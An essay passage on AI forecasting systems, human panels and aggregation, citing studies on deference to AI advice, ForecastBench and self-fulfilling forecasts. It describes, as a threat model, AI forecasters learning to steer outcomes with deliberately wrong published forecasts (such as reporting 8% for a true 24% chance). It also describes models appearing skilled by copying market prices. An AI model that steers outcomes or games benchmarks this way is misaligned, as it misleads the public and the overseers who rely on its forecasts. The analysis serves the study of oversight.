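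A little diversity among models seems to make their forecasts more accurate. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised. When the groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 with the same background information, a standard measure of error fell by about 4%. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve. A panel would therefore learn more from a few different systems than from many copies of the best one.

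Shared errors and steering call for different remedies. If three models overestimate the chance of "yes" only because they learned from the same newspapers, a panel that knows about the bias can subtract it. Models that have learned to steer the outcome in the same direction would be harder to correct, because the panel would have to notice both that the forecasts were wrong and that they were useful to the forecasters.

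### Whether people judge for themselves

The panel adds little protection if its members copy the models' forecasts. Spiro looked for copying among Metaculus users on 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first forecast after January 2023. The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20.

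But the crowd and the models had also both moved toward the eventual outcome, as forecasts should when news arrives. Once Spiro allowed for that movement, the models' remaining effect on the crowd was small and could have been chance. For every 10 points between the crowd's old forecast and the models', the crowd moved an extra 0.2 points toward the models (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7).

This is weak evidence that people don't copy model forecasts. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also produced the models' forecasts in 2025, using models that nobody could have consulted in early 2023 and whose training data may have included some of the outcomes. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to the models, because their own combined forecasts were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of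 the three models. Many people who ask a chatbot about the future have no such record, and by 2026 models were far stronger.

People may share the models' errors without copying their forecasts. When Spiro sorted questions by subject, the crowd's biases before ChatGPT closely matched the models', and both were far too confident that technological events would happen. This is probably because the models learned from human writing. There were only five subjects, and the match disappeared in later questions, so the pattern may be noise. If it is real, a panel meant to catch the models' errors would tend to miss the ones they share.

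In experiments on advice, people often keep their first judgement when an AI system gives a different answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether a defendant would be rearrested. When the AI system's answer differed from their first judgement, people switched to it only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

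The researchers compared this with a procedure in which the person and the AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. This procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person agreed with the AI system 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong.

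That last figure matters for steering because a steered forecast is wrong. Out of every 100 cases, the AI system contradicted the first person correctly in 21 and wrongly in 13. At the rates above, an independent second person gets about 21 of these 34 cases right, and a person who receives the AI system's advice gets about 17.5. If the system had instead contradicted people correctly in 13 cases and wrongly in 21, the same rates would give about 19 right for the independent person and 21 for the advised one. Keeping people independent therefore improved accuracy because the system was usually right when it disagreed with the first person, and it might not help against a system that often gave steered forecasts.

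None of these tasks involved a public forecast, and people may treat probabilities differently from diagnoses. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites an experiment in which AI assistants improved people's forecasting accuracy by 23% without making their forecasts more alike. If the same held for a panel, its members could use AI systems for research and still disagree enough for averaging their forecasts to be worthwhile.

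### Machines that copy the crowd

Forecasting models can also copy people. Many benchmark questions come from prediction markets, where the current price is public. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can find this price and repeat it, appearing to match human forecasters without doing any forecasting. Human traders can see the price too, but they make money only by improving on it.

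ForecastBench supplies a market price with half of its questions. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared the accuracy of 527 entrants with that of the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison puts entrants at a slight disadvantage because the benchmark scores them against a price ten days newer than the one they see. The superforecasters, who were also shown prices, and one AI system came closest to beating the market.

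The benchmark's operators also ran their own models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points, the typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. In these runs, nearly all the apparent skill came from the market. Specialised systems may do much better without a price, but Good Judgment suspects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that other entrants also fetch live prices.

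A panel risks counting the same evidence several times. Suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 60%. An AI system reads the price and reports 58%, and the panel, which has looked at the same market, takes this as confirmation and publishes 59%. Traders see the published figure and leave the price where it was. Three sources now agree, although nobody has added any information since the first traders placed their bets. Those traders may also be AI systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, though his company would benefit if people believed him.

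The panel could ask for forecasts made without access to market prices and add the market price at the end. An early experiment supports combining separate forecasts in this way. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* reports that GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when researchers showed them the median human forecast, but that averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. It would be difficult to keep prices from a system that searches the web, because news articles quote them.

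### The combined figure is still public

Even if aggregation works as intended, and the ten airline forecasters and the panel together publish almost exactly 33.3%, suppliers still read the figure and some refuse credit, so the chance of bankruptcy is 13 points higher than if the panel had published 0%. Aggregation limits who can choose the number, but it does not change the response function. If suppliers reacted only when the figure crossed a threshold, there might be no correct figure for the panel to publish, however many forecasters it consulted.

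People may even react more to a forecast when its source is human. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran experiments based on a puzzle in which people take either Box B alone or both Box A and Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% of participants took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents.

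The researchers then described similar choices in everyday settings, such as a job interview. Participants gave up the sure gain in 10.6% of answers when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI system had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. Because these were predictions of a person's own choice, which the person had not seen, we can infer little from the results about how strongly people react to a published forecast of an election or an epidemic. But the results are a reason to doubt that putting a panel's name on a forecast would weaken its effect.

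Aggregation also does not stop the audience from steering the outcome. Someone who has bet on whether the airline survives has the same reason to help or harm it, whoever produced the forecast. The panel also gives such a person a new target, since bribing or misleading a few named experts may be easier than tampering with ten AI systems, particularly if the experts have the final say on how much weight each system gets.

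### The cost of waiting for people

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a blogger's trial of a system from the startup FutureSearch on a question about the common cold. The system read 212 sources and produced a forecast in five minutes for $8. Hiring human superforecasters for such a question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. If cases in an epidemic double every week, there will be four times as many by the time a panel publishes a forecast after two weeks of deliberation. Panels therefore suit a few important questions that change slowly, and most forecasts would have to go without one.

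Averaging a forecast with people's less accurate ones can also make it worse. Suppose an AI system is typically wrong by 5 percentage points and a panel by 10, and their errors are independent. A plain average is typically wrong by √(5² + 10²)/2, or about 5.6 points, which is worse than the system alone. Giving the system 80% of the weight reduces the error to about 4.5 points, which is better than either alone. If the panel is typically wrong by 20 points, the best weight for the system is 94%, and the error is about 4.9 points.

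Even a much weaker panel can improve accuracy slightly if it has the right weight, but a panel with 6% of the weight provides almost no protection against steering. In the airline example with a single system, the system would score best by reporting about 8%, although the true chance would be about 24%. The better machines become relative to people, the more accuracy a forecaster must give up to keep people's judgement influential. Using several competing systems avoids some of this loss, since their weights can limit one another.

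Berger and colleagues found a case in which human input did harm. People working alone to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance. On this task, the procedure with an independent second person did worse than showing people the AI system's advice with some kinds of explanation.

How much is lost by using a human panel depends on how much better than people a forecaster can be. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues, which might mean there is little room for improvement. The blogger nevertheless puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI systems will become far better than the best people. If they stop near the human level, the main drawback of a panel would be delay.

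The barrier works only if the raw forecasts stay behind it. FutureSearch and its competitors already sell theirs, and Preseen's founder says that hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Traders who buy the raw forecasts could act on them while a health agency is still carefully combining forecasts for the public. An agency could keep control of systems that it built or licensed exclusively, but it couldn't stop anyone from asking a commercial system the same question.

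No published study appears to have tested such a barrier directly. Research by Berger and colleagues comes closest, but it measured accuracy in cases that the judgements could not change. A direct test would need many similar events that respond to forecasts, such as journey times on a city's roads. A navigation service could publish one system's forecast on some randomly chosen days and a combined human and machine forecast on others, while rewarding the systems for accuracy throughout. Researchers could then see whether the systems learned to shift traffic less when people helped make the published forecast, and how many minutes drivers lost waiting for it.
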